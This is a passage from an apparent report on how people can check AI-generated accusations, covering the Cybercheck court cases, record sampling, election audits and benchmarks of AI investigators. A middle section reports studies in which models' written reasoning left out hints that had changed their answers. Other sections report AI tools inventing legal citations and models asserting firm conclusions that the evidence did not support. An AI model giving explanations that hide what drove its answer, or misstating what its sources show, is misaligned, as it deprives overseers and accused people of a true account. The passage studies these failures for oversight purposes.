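One dated log entry from either wireless device could have settled the question, but Cybercheck had not kept any. "We couldn't realistically do that because it's zettabytes of data," Mosher testified in another case. A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes. That would explain why the company didn't store everything the software reads, but not why it couldn't store the few lines a murder charge depended on.

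In a third case, the whole search covered 1.1 petabytes, about a millionth of a zettabyte, according to a defence filing described in an NBC News report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The decisive item would have been a record of a device trying to connect to a security camera's Wi-Fi.

Mosher testified that Cybercheck also did not archive information that contradicted its conclusions, for example about who owned an email address, even though its algorithms used that information to calculate the accuracy score. An overseer could therefore see the score but not the information that had lowered it.

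#### The accuracy figures

Cybercheck gave 93.13% for Mendoza, 97.25% for a suspect in Texas and 98.2% for two men in the Akron case with the security camera. Mosher also testified that in about 2,900 searches since January 2021, only one person had turned out not to be where Cybercheck had placed them.

These figures do not fit together. If a stated accuracy of 93.13% meant that the location was right 93.13% of the time, 2,900 searches at that accuracy would produce about 200 misses. Even at 98.2%, there would be about 50. Either the percentages meant something else or the company was not finding most of its misses. The second is quite possible, since about 1,900 of the searches were for someone's past location, which is often impossible to confirm. Nobody outside the company could work out what the percentages meant, because Cybercheck did not record how it calculated them.

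#### The printer, the router and the email address

In Midland County, Texas, sheriff's deputies suspected Sergio Cerna of murdering his former girlfriend. He had sent her threatening messages, but nothing placed him near the scene. Cybercheck reported that his cyber profile had contacted a wireless LaserJet printer near the scene. In January 2024 the judge held a Daubert hearing to decide whether this expert evidence was reliable enough for a jury. By then nobody could find the printer. Halfway through the hearing, before the defence had questioned Mosher, the prosecutor withdrew the Cybercheck evidence, and a jury later convicted Cerna without it.

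Other police forces found similar problems when they checked a single detail. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation served a search warrant for an email account that Cybercheck had linked to a suspect, and the provider said the address had never existed. A detective in Aurora, Colorado, visited a house where a suspect's profile had supposedly contacted a router. The resident had lived there for more than 20 years and had never had a router by that name.

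An evidence trail makes easy checks like these possible. Mosher said that any skilled investigator could reproduce a Cybercheck report from public sources. Researchers at the SANS Institute, a security training company where Mosher had taken courses, reviewed some of the reports for Wired and thought this highly unlikely. They said that finding out that a device has contacted a network requires intercepting the signal or getting into the device or the network's logs, none of which are public. The company did not address the point about network logs, but replied that outside analysts do replicate its findings by hand and that prosecutions go ahead only on evidence that the police have gathered and verified.

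A missing evidence trail can make a correct accusation useless, as well as hide a false one. Cybercheck, which was sometimes right, told police in South Elgin, Illinois, that an abducted girl and her mother were in Oregon, where they had been living. But the report cited no evidence, so a sergeant could not get a search warrant with it. The girl came home only after a shop worker in North Carolina recognised her mother from a television programme.

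#### What the courts did

Prosecutors in Summit County, which includes Akron, used Cybercheck or planned to use it in ten cases. They withdrew the report in Mendoza's case two days before a Daubert hearing, and later withdrew Cybercheck evidence in three more cases. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024, so the software may have named the right man, but his plea is not evidence that it had located him.

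In two other Akron cases, juries heard Cybercheck evidence and convicted Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black of murder. Neither man's lawyers challenged the evidence at trial. The Ohio Court of Appeals affirmed both convictions, in *State v. Mahdi* (2023) and *State v. Black* (2024). Black argued on appeal that the jury should never have heard Mosher's testimony. The judges assumed, without deciding, that he was right, but upheld his conviction because of the other evidence. Witnesses had seen Black leave a party with the driver of the car used in the shooting and return with him, and Black then spent 19 months on the run.

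The prosecutors' chief counsel told Wired that in the cases that went to trial, Cybercheck had found things that detectives also found. This would be stronger evidence if the software had been run without information based on the detectives' theory. In Black's case, the police had given Mosher the phone numbers they linked to their suspect and asked where the suspect was around the time of the murder.

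Prosecutors won one appeal about Cybercheck, but the court did not say that the software worked. The judge in Javion Rankin's case had ordered them to hand over the software for his trial. When they could not, she excluded the Cybercheck report, having tried to reproduce its results on Google herself. According to FindLaw's *State of Ohio, Appellant v. Javion D. Rankin, Appellee*, the appeal court reversed her decision in September 2024 because judges may not do their own research into the facts. It told her to apply the rules on disclosure instead.

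Mosher's testimony has also been questioned. He told a Colorado court that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases, but prosecutors in Canada said he had testified in neither. The company called it a misunderstanding. He said at one hearing that the University of Saskatchewan had peer-reviewed Cybercheck, but the university denied it. In 2024 the Summit County sheriff's office was investigating whether he had lied under oath.

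The latest case to end was in New York, where state police arrested Edward Holley in 2023 for the murder of Megan McDonald 20 years earlier, citing "cyber DNA" from Cybercheck. Gomez (2024) reports in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* that they already knew local prosecutors had concerns about it. The Cybercheck evidence never reached a jury. Holley's first trial ended without a verdict. A second jury acquitted him on 18 March 2026 (Gomez, 2026, *Edward Holley speaks out after acquittal in Megan McDonald murder retrial*), after he had spent more than two years in jail. The acquittal doesn't prove that Cybercheck was wrong about him, because some jurors still thought he might have done it, though they told News 12 that the case had "a lot of holes".

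### Written explanations that are not the reason

A language model will usually give many reasons for its answer, unlike Cybercheck, which gave almost none. Those reasons may read like an evidence trail, but they do not always describe how the model reached its answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, but the network had not used it.

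Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the problem of accusations. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer.

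In an accuser's file, the hint might be a manager's note that reads "I think it was Ames". The accuser could name Ames because of the note and then write three paragraphs about roster entries. An overseer would think the accuser had identified Ames from the rosters, when it had relied on the manager's opinion.

Both models are old, and the test was designed to provoke the problem. It was rarer on more ordinary questions. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is further south than another and then the reverse. They looked for cases where a model argued for the same answer both times. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, in only 0.04%.

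Whether an explanation gives the accuser's real reason matters more for some accusations than for others. If the contractor's director really paid the officer £8,000, the payment is evidence whatever made the accuser look for it, so the overseer can ignore the explanation and judge the records. If the accusation rests on 4,000 weak signals, a summary of five of them may have little to do with the score, and the overseer has nothing else to read. The real reason also matters when the accuser may have relied on something it should not have used, such as the officer's ethnicity. To find that out, someone has to change the evidence and see whether the accusation changes.

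### Citations that do not support the claim

An explanation with a source for every sentence looks easier to trust, but the sources may not exist or may not support the sentence. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) mentions a lawsuit against Walmart in which a law firm's AI tool invented eight of the nine citations it supplied. By November 2026 a public database listed 2,292 court cases with fabricated or suspect AI content.

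An invented source is fairly easy to catch because the overseer can't find it, but a real source that supports something slightly different is harder to catch. Hobbs and Hinson give an example from their own company, where an AI-drafted message credited a lawyer with an appeal that he had only written about. The lawyer and the decision were both real, and nobody noticed the mistake before the message went out. A report could similarly accuse the officer who investigated a missing payment of taking it.

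Models make such errors even when they have the right document. An October 2026 leaderboard measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a text. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. So the overseer has to open each source that an accusation depends on and read the passage, which is practical for three decisive items but not for 4,000.

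### GauntletScore

GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company Genstrata sells, is an attempt to automate this kind of check and leave a trail. It takes a claim and a source text and decides whether the text supports the claim. Three AI models from different companies act as readers, but none of them gives the verdict alone:

1. The system splits the claim into parts and puts each part to the readers as a question with a fixed set of answers.
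2. It stores every answer, with the reader that gave it, the source and the strength of the answer.
3. A fixed Bayesian rule combines the answers. It starts from even odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each answer, up to a cap. Answers that share an origin count once.
4. An answer that contradicts the claim counts only if a second reader agrees. The third reader, which is slower and more expensive, steps in unless the first two are both confident that the text supports the claim.

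Genstrata has not published the cap, so the figure of 10 used here is hypothetical. If no answer can multiply the odds by more than 10, one answer can raise the probability from 50% to at most 91%, however certain the reader is, and reaching 99% takes a second answer. Without a cap, one overconfident reader can determine the result alone, as happened with the models that assumed no nurse ever performs surgery.

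Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore on 29,320 claims from 11 public datasets, with its rules fixed in advance. It accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 79.51%, effectively tied with the best published system's 79.45%. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore also did about as well as its own third reader working alone. The stored answers therefore didn't reduce accuracy or clearly improve it.

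At those rates, GauntletScore cannot replace reading the decisive items. Suppose an accusation contains 20 statements and the records support 18 of them. GauntletScore would wrongly reject about three of the 18 and, if its errors are independent, would have a 40% chance of accepting at least one of the two unsupported statements.

The trail did help its designers find a weak point. They could trace every verdict to the stage that decided it, and they saw that a rule for comparing numbers had rejected 107 supported claims and only 29 unsupported ones. The test contained many more supported claims, so the rule had rejected nearly the same share of each kind, 0.47% of the supported claims and 0.45% of the unsupported ones. Where it decided the outcome, it did about as well as rejecting claims at random. A fault like this would be very hard to find in a single model that returns only a verdict.

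The test covered only part of what an overseer would need. Each claim came with its source text, so the system did not have to search for evidence or weigh one source against another, and the rule about shared origins had little effect. Support for a claim also doesn't establish guilt. GauntletScore might correctly find that the log shows the officer's login was used to open the bid, but this wouldn't show who was at the keyboard. It also starts from even odds, which would be far too high for an accusation of bribery when one officer in 1,000 is corrupt.

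Outsiders cannot audit the system either. Genstrata released its verdict on every test claim, so anyone can check the score. But it kept the rules, the thresholds and the names of the readers secret, and the published files do not include the stored answers. An overseer who relied on such a system would need access to those answers for the case under review.

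## Sampling the records and knowing what a sample can show

Even with a good evidence trail, people leave most of the records unread. An accusation against a police officer might depend on 40 decisive items and draw on a million other records, such as shift entries that show an ordinary roster. An overseer can check a random sample of the million, chosen so that each record is equally likely to be picked, and work out how many errors the unread records could still contain.

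### The rule of three

Suppose the overseer draws 300 records at random, compares each with its original source and finds no errors. Some of the unread records may still be false, because a sample can miss errors by luck. If a share *p* of all the records is false, one random record is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random records are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this probability 5%:

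(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a random sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3 divided by the sample size. For 300 clean checks, that is 1%. If the true error rate were 1% or more, a sample of 300 would come out clean at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how common errors were likely to be before anyone checked.

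The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 if the sample contains one error and 6.3 if it contains two. Two errors in 300 records put the bound at 2.1%. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks with no errors give almost the same bound for 100,000 records as for 100 million.

### One false record among a million

If at most 1% of a million records are false, up to 10,000 could still be false. If only one record is false and the accusation depends on it, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the overseer would need to check 950,000 records.

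Even if only 1% of records are false, there is a 33% chance that at least one of the 40 decisive items is false, assuming the errors are independent. The overseer should therefore check every decisive item and sample only the rest.

### A budget for one case

Suppose a decisive item takes three hours to check, because someone has to get the original from a bank or a phone company, and a supporting record takes ten minutes. The 40 decisive items then take 120 hours. The cost of the sample depends on how low the bound has to be:

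| Supporting records checked, all correct | Hours | Upper bound on the error rate | False records that could remain | Chance of including one particular record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 500 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 3% |

The right row depends on what the supporting records are used to show. If they show that 10% of shifts run late, a 1% error rate could move that figure only to between 9% and 11%. A sample of 300 would be enough, and the whole check would take 170 hours, or about a month for one person. But if the accusation depends on a pattern that appears in only one innocent file in 1,000, errors in 1% of the records could make the pattern appear in innocent files far more often than that, and 300 checks would be far too few.

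A sample is also a poor way to find a single record that would clear the accused, but the accused may know where it is.

### Stratified sampling

Suppose that door readers created 980,000 of the million records, supervisors typed the other 20,000, and 10% of the typed ones are wrong. A simple random sample of 300 would include about six typed records and have a 55% chance of containing no errors.

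In a stratified sample, the overseer divides the records into groups and samples each one separately. With 150 records from each group, the overseer would expect to find about 15 errors among the typed records and be practically certain to find at least one. The bound for the door records would be weaker, 2% instead of about 1%. To estimate the error rate for the whole collection, the overseer must weight each group by its size, so an error rate of 10% in the typed records adds only 0.2 percentage points to the total.

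*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends simple random samples for most lawsuits and stratified samples where there is a specific reason to think that groups differ. There is usually such a reason with linked records, because they come from different databases with different faults.

### Who draws the sample, and when

If the accuser draws the sample, it can leave out the records it has marked as doubtful, and the sample will be clean however large it is. Even without intending to deceive, it may pick the records that are easiest to confirm. The overseer should therefore draw the sample, but only after the accuser has handed over the final accusation and the full list of records behind it. If the accuser knew in advance which records the overseer would check, it could take more care over those and neglect the rest.

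The overseer should also log every draw. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 contains no false records about 5% of the time, so someone who can draw 20 samples and report the best one has a 63% chance of getting at least one with no false records. If the accuser changes the accusation after seeing the results, the overseer needs to draw a new sample.

Colorado's election officials roll twenty ten-sided dice in a public meeting to show that nobody chose the sample, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The digits become the seed, a starting number that software uses to select the ballots to check. An overseer can choose a sample the same way after storing a hash of the accuser's list. Anyone with the list, the seed and the software can then confirm the selection.

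### Checking the documents that a machine discarded

American lawyers have years of experience with this kind of sampling. In a civil lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that the other side has properly requested, called responsive documents. Each side may have millions of documents to search, so software often does much of the sorting.

People are poor judges of how well such a search has gone. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced legal staff thought their keyword searches were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents, when they were finding about 20%.

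Lawyers now use samples to estimate recall, the share of all responsive documents that the search found, and elusion, the share of discarded documents that were responsive. People easily mistake low elusion for high recall. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a million documents include 100,000 responsive ones. The software selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are responsive, and discards 900,000. Elusion is only 5%, but 5% of 900,000 is 45,000 missed documents, so recall is 55%.

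When responsive documents are rare, even a large sample gives an imprecise estimate of recall. In another of their examples, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are responsive, and reviewers find 10 responsive ones in a sample of 1,500 discarded documents. The best estimate of recall is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the 10,000 as known when it is also an estimate.

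Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells AI review software, so they have an interest in courts accepting such statistics. But their advice would make the checks stricter. For example, they say that reviewers checking a sample should not know at first how the software classified each document. The reviewers can then look again at any disagreements, as long as they log every decision they change.

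#### Protocols for generative AI

In July 2026 a California court approved an unusually detailed agreement in *James v. Cerebras*, in which authors accuse the chip company Cerebras of training language models on pirated books. If either side uses AI to decide which documents to hand over, it must disclose its prompts and test a random sample of the documents the AI excluded. The sample must be large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, and the parties expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant (the elusion rate), according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). If the rate is higher, they must confer and correct the problem, according to the lawyer Kelly Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*.

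At 95% confidence, the usual formula requires a sample of about 2,400 documents for a margin of two points, compared with 385 for the more common five points. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the parties disagreed over both the margin and the confidence level. According to the law firm Sidley, the plaintiffs wanted two points at 98% confidence, which would take about 3,400 documents, while OpenAI proposed five points at 95%. They also disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion.

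A limit on elusion can still allow an AI to miss most of the responsive documents. Suppose that 40,000 of a million documents are responsive and the AI discards 900,000. At 3% elusion, it would miss 27,000 of the 40,000, or about two thirds. The Cerebras agreement also requires the parties to report recall, which would reveal this.

#### Disagreement about what counts as an error

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) re-examined a law firm's test of two Relativity tools on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. An expert had read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 responsive. On those 73, the generative AI tool had a recall of 88% (interval 78% to 94%), and an older machine-learning process had a recall of 64% (interval 52% to 75%).

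Cormack and Grossman, who developed rival methods, concluded that the two tools were comparable, although the new tool's interval lies entirely above the older one's. The older process counted a document only if contract lawyers also approved it, and they had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted. Without that filter, the older tool's recall was 97%, but it selected about three quarters of the collection to reach that figure.

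Confidence intervals account for chance in drawing the sample, but not for disagreement among reviewers about what they are looking for. Reviewers can usually agree that a roster has the wrong date, but they are more likely to disagree about whether a shift entry is "suspicious", just as they might about whether a document is responsive to a legal request. The overseer should therefore write down what counts as an error before anyone sees the sample.

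#### Who may see the results

In most lawsuits, the side that runs the AI also draws the sample and checks it. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn let generative AI make the final decisions about which documents were responsive, while people checked samples of its output. The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates and other figures. The court refused because they had pointed only to the number of documents, about 204,000, and had not identified a specific deficiency (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, 2026).

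In the same week, another order from the same district had the opposite result. It required Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the documents that reviewers had marked as non-responsive when they trained Uber's software, according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026).

The LinkedIn rule may suit a dispute between two well-funded companies over the cost of handing over documents, but it would be a bad rule for accusations. An accused person can hardly point to a specific error in records that nobody has read, and a sample is often the only way to find one.

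### Risk-limiting audits of elections

Election officials face a similar problem when they must show that machines counted the votes correctly without recounting them all by hand. In Colorado's risk-limiting audits, officials draw paper ballots at random, and teams from both parties compare each one with the machine's record. According to the nonprofit Verified Voting, the audit continues until the evidence meets a preset limit or officials have counted every ballot by hand.

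The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) define this limit, the risk limit, as the largest probability that the audit will fail to detect and correct a wrong result. With a limit of 3%, a wrong result has at most a 3% chance of passing the audit. It would be a form of the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude that a result that passes has a 3% chance of being wrong.

Boulder County's *2025 Coordinated Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the county checked 93 of its 121,584 ballot cards against a risk limit of 3% and found no discrepancies. So few cards can be enough when the margin is wide. One local ballot measure passed by 21,082 votes to 11,435. Each misread card can change the margin by at most two votes, so the machines would have had to misread at least 4,824 cards, or 4% of the total, to reverse the result. If they had, the chance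 that 93 random cards would include none of the misread ones is about 2.3%, below the limit. If the measure had passed by only 100 votes, about 50 misread cards could have changed the winner, and the county would have had to check more than 8,000 cards and find no discrepancies.

So the margin of victory matters more than the size of the sample. Georgia hand-counted more than a million ballots in November 2026 and found a 99.98% match, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). That match would be overwhelming evidence for the result of a race won by ten percentage points, but it might not settle a race won by 0.01 points.

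Auditors can save even more work by testing only the result that matters. In simulations that included data from India's 2014 election, Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026, *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*) found that confirming that a party had won a majority, without confirming every seat it won, cut the number of ballots inspected by a factor of almost 1,000.

An overseer can copy this approach by working out how many supporting records would have to be false for the accusation to fail. If it would fail at an error rate of 2%, 174 checks that find no errors meet a risk limit of 3%. The overseer also has to decide in advance what to do if a check finds an error, because someone who keeps adding records until the result looks good will exceed the risk limit. A simple solution is to allow two rounds of checks and give each half of the risk limit.

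Colorado can fall back on a full hand count, but no overseer can read a million records. If the sample does not meet the limit, the overseer should set the accusation aside until the accuser supports it with records people can check.

### What sampling cannot test

In November 2026 Republicans in six Colorado counties refused to certify the midterm results, which did not change the outcome. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Boulder's Republicans complained that the audit covered only races with wide margins and that they could not verify signatures, software security or who had handled the ballots. One of them said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing. They were right that comparing ballots with machine records does not test signatures, software security or ballot handling. Those need other checks. In 2025, for example, Boulder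 rejected 914 mail ballots because of their signatures before the audit began.

A sample of an accuser's records has similar limits. It cannot include a record that nobody made, such as the missing record in the child benefit case of a family's return journey by ferry. It also cannot show whether guilt follows from the records. If the overseer checked all million records instead of 300, she would know the error rate exactly, but an officer with odd shift entries could still be innocent.

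To find out how often the accuser draws the wrong conclusion from true records, an overseer has to sample its accusations and compare them with cases where the answer is known.

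## Measuring how often the AI is right when the answer is known

An overseer who cannot check a particular accusation can still measure how often the AI system is right on cases with known outcomes. A police force could take 500 old misconduct cases whose outcomes it knows and give the system only the records that existed before anyone investigated. Suppose the system accuses 95 of the 100 guilty officers and 4 of the 400 innocent ones. Its detection rate is then 95% and its false positive rate is 1%. The overseer can measure both rates without understanding how the system works.

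In this test, 96% of the accusations are correct. As with the roster pattern, the share would be lower in a real workforce, about 49% if 1% of officers are guilty. Even that figure is uncertain. The AI wrongly accused four of the 400 innocent officers, which is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, 29% of accusations would be correct.

The police example also leaves out cases where the right answer is that the records are inconclusive. An AI that has never faced such cases may accuse someone every time.

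### Accidents and defects with an official finding

Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, tested AI investigators on cases of this kind. Their dataset, Nautil, contains 731 investigations of transport and chemical accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. In 336 of them, the right answer is to leave the case open, usually because official investigators could not determine the cause.

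The AI investigator starts with a short brief, a few records and a list of the other records' titles. A typical case has 115 items of evidence, and the largest has 682. The investigator can request up to 12 items at a time over at most 15 rounds. It must finish by declaring the case either closed, with a cause and citations, or not closed, with a list of what is missing.

The main results come from 64 test cases based on official reports, of which 23 had a determined cause and 41 did not. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is not the company's strongest model, identified the right cause in 84% of cases. It closed all 23 cases with a determined cause, but also 17 of the 41 it should have left open. In 91% of its answers, it presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it.

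One of the 17 was a small plane that failed to climb on its third attempt at take-off and hit trees. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. A later test had found a weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised it, and the maintenance records were missing. Gemini closed the case even though it wrote that the cause of the weak cylinder could not be determined.

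GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, reached a conclusion in only six of the 41 undetermined cases, but it also failed to reach one in five of the 23 determined cases. Its result is only a rough guide because it helped build the dataset. The test is also small, so the figure of 17 out of 41 (41%) has a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 57%.

#### A rule that ignores the evidence

Bi and colleagues score the decision to close a case by balanced accuracy, which here counts the investigator as correct when it closes a determined case or leaves an undetermined one open. Gemini scored 79.3, lower than the 83.0 scored by a rule that uses no evidence.

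The rule depends only on which organisation investigated. It closes every case from four transport and chemical-safety boards and leaves open every case from the American aviation and vehicle-defect investigators. This works because 110 of the 140 board cases in Nautil have a determined cause, compared with 26 of the 272 cases from the other two sources.

A misconduct accuser could take the same shortcut. If most complaints from one police station had ended in a finding of guilt, the accuser could score well by accusing everyone at that station. The overseer should therefore calculate what the simplest rule would score on the same cases, and then measure the accuser's accuracy within each source. The source-only rule scores exactly 50 when accuracy is measured within each source, and Gemini scored 77.0. But two of the three sources had only two or three determined cases, so the 77.0 is imprecise.

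#### Three tests and what training changed

Bi and colleagues use three tests, the first of which is accuracy in closing cases. In the second, they delete the records that a conclusion depends on and see whether the model stops closing the case. They compare this with deleting the same number of other records, since a model might stop merely because it has fewer records. In the third, another AI model marks the final answer against a checklist, which includes whether the cause is right, whether the answer overstates the evidence, and whether the cited records support the claims.

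The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, first on 545 example investigations written by GPT-6 Sol, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it mainly for making the right decision about closing.

| Result on the 64 cases, or on 23 of them for deleted evidence | Small model, untrained | After the examples | After reinforcement learning | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
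| Balanced accuracy | 49.9 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 79.3 |
| Balanced accuracy within each source | 48.2 | 60.4 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| Fall in closures when key evidence is deleted, compared with deleting other records | 6 points | 26 points | 16 points | 7 points |
| Right cause | 54% | 56% | 62% | 84% |
| Overstated answers | 97% | 35% | 38% | 91% |
| Right cause without overstatement | 3% | 43% | 36% | 9% |

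The examples hardly improved the small model's ability to find causes, but they made it far more careful about what it asserted. It became too reluctant to close cases, closing only 45% of those with a determined cause. Reinforcement learning corrected this and gave the highest balanced accuracy in the table, 83.3, but the model's decisions then depended less on the evidence. An overseer who saw only the balanced accuracy would have missed that change. The score may also overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers chose this version partly by its results on 22 of the 64 test cases.

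When the researchers left every example of an open case out of the training data, the trained model never left a case open. Adding the checklist marks to the reward for every answer had the opposite effect, and the model closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed.

#### Who marks the answers

The 91% overstatement rate is from answers judged by GPT-6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same Gemini answers and found overstatement in 55%. For the small model trained on examples, the two judges found it in 35% and 11%. Three AI judges marked a set of 50 answers and found overstatement in 70%, 28% and 72%, although each pair of judges agreed 88% of the time about whether the cause was right.

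All three judges found that the trained models overstated much less than the untrained ones, so the comparison is more reliable than any single percentage. The checklist also makes some results nearly automatic, because a judge that knows the official answer is "undetermined" will tend to mark any firm conclusion as overstated. GPT-6 Sol did so for all 17 cases that Gemini should have left open. An overseer who needs an absolute rate should have people mark a sample of the answers, using a written definition of overstatement.

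### Attacks hidden in a company's logs

An investigator can also identify the real wrongdoing but blame innocent activity along with it. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 74 simulated cyberattacks. The researchers, who work for Legion Security, built software that generates an imaginary company's records, including logins, emails, file activity and network traffic. One simulated company had more than 300 employees and 600,000 recorded events, and another had over two million events.

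The software also adds innocent activity that looks suspicious, such as late-night work, logins from abroad and bulk file downloads. The AI agent gets a short alert, perhaps with one email address, and must search the logs and report what happened. Its report lists indicators of the attack, which are the internet addresses, domains, links and email addresses used in it.

Amouyal and colleagues tried five ways of organising the agent's work, all with GPT-5.5. The agent found 82% to 88% of the true indicators (recall), but only 61% to 72% of the indicators it reported were correct (precision). In a report with 20 indicators, about six to eight would therefore be wrong.

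Adding noise reduced precision only slightly. For one type of agent, tripling the suspicious but innocent activity reduced precision from 0.69 to 0.67, and tripling the number of events reduced it to 0.65. Precision varied more with the choice of model, ranging from 0.40 to 0.85 in tests of four other models on the smaller company. However, the agent with the highest precision reported only 37% of the expected findings.

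The agents did relatively poorly on the cases most like an accusation against an employee. They reported 52% to 72% of the expected findings when someone about to resign downloaded large numbers of files, and 57% to 83% when someone stole source code. These thieves used their own passwords and had permission to open the files, so no single event was clearly wrong. The agent had to notice that the amount or timing was unusual for that person, much as an overseer would when looking at a pattern of shift entries.

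LEGION does not show how often an agent would accuse someone when nothing had happened, because every scenario contains an attack. An overseer would need to add alerts with innocent explanations to measure that. LEGION also does not show whether people would do better, because the researchers have not finished their comparison with human investigators.

### Finding which AI agent caused a failure

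The accused may itself be a software agent. When a team of AI agents fails at a task, developers want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 such teams. Three experts looked for the decisive error in each failure, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The work took them 84 hours in total, and they were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers, which they settled by discussion.

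In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a mistake was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. A different method was best at identifying the step where the mistake happened, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, slightly better than the 12% or so expected from guessing. Both results are for GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Results from 2026 are much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI agent to diagram which steps in the log relied on which earlier ones. A second agent then follows the error backwards through the diagram and checks each link against the original log. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also works backwards from the final result, but uses fixed rules to select the relevant steps and then asks a model for one verdict.

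| Cases | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all | Best in 2025, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs (about 9 steps) | Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, long logs (about 52 steps) | Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, all | Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |

Across the short and long logs combined, Bakish and colleagues' method found the right agent in about 69% of cases and the right step in 47%. Luo and colleagues' method had nearly the same results, but with some extra help, because their model was given the correct answer to the task the team of agents had failed.

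Finding the fault is harder in longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. The paper's own method, using the small model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the responsible agent in 51.1% of cases and the exact step in 24.1%. Luo and colleagues got similar results with another small model. Here too, a crude rule did fairly well, since always blaming the agent most often at fault in that type of task would be right 40.3% of the time.

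The answer key is less certain for long logs. When two people separately annotated the same LongRCA failure, they agreed on which agent was at fault in 66.1% of comparisons and on the exact step in 40.3%. Experts resolved the disagreements, but some of the AI's answers that were marked wrong may still be defensible.

Sometimes the log does not contain enough information for anyone to give the right answer. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not everything it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these gaps make at least 21% of Who&When's cases impossible to attribute reliably. On the paper's own set of 220 failures, giving the AI complete logs raised its accuracy at naming the agent from 54% to 66%, and at naming the step from 17% to 30%. An AI with an incomplete log should be able to answer "cannot tell", but these tests count only a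 named agent and step as correct.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

An accuser can name the right culprit but misidentify the mistake, because finding the mistake is harder. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, tested eight models on fraud reviews in an online shop, moderation decisions on a copy of Reddit, and disputed Wikipedia edits. In many tasks, the first page suggests the wrong verdict and the decisive evidence is on another page.

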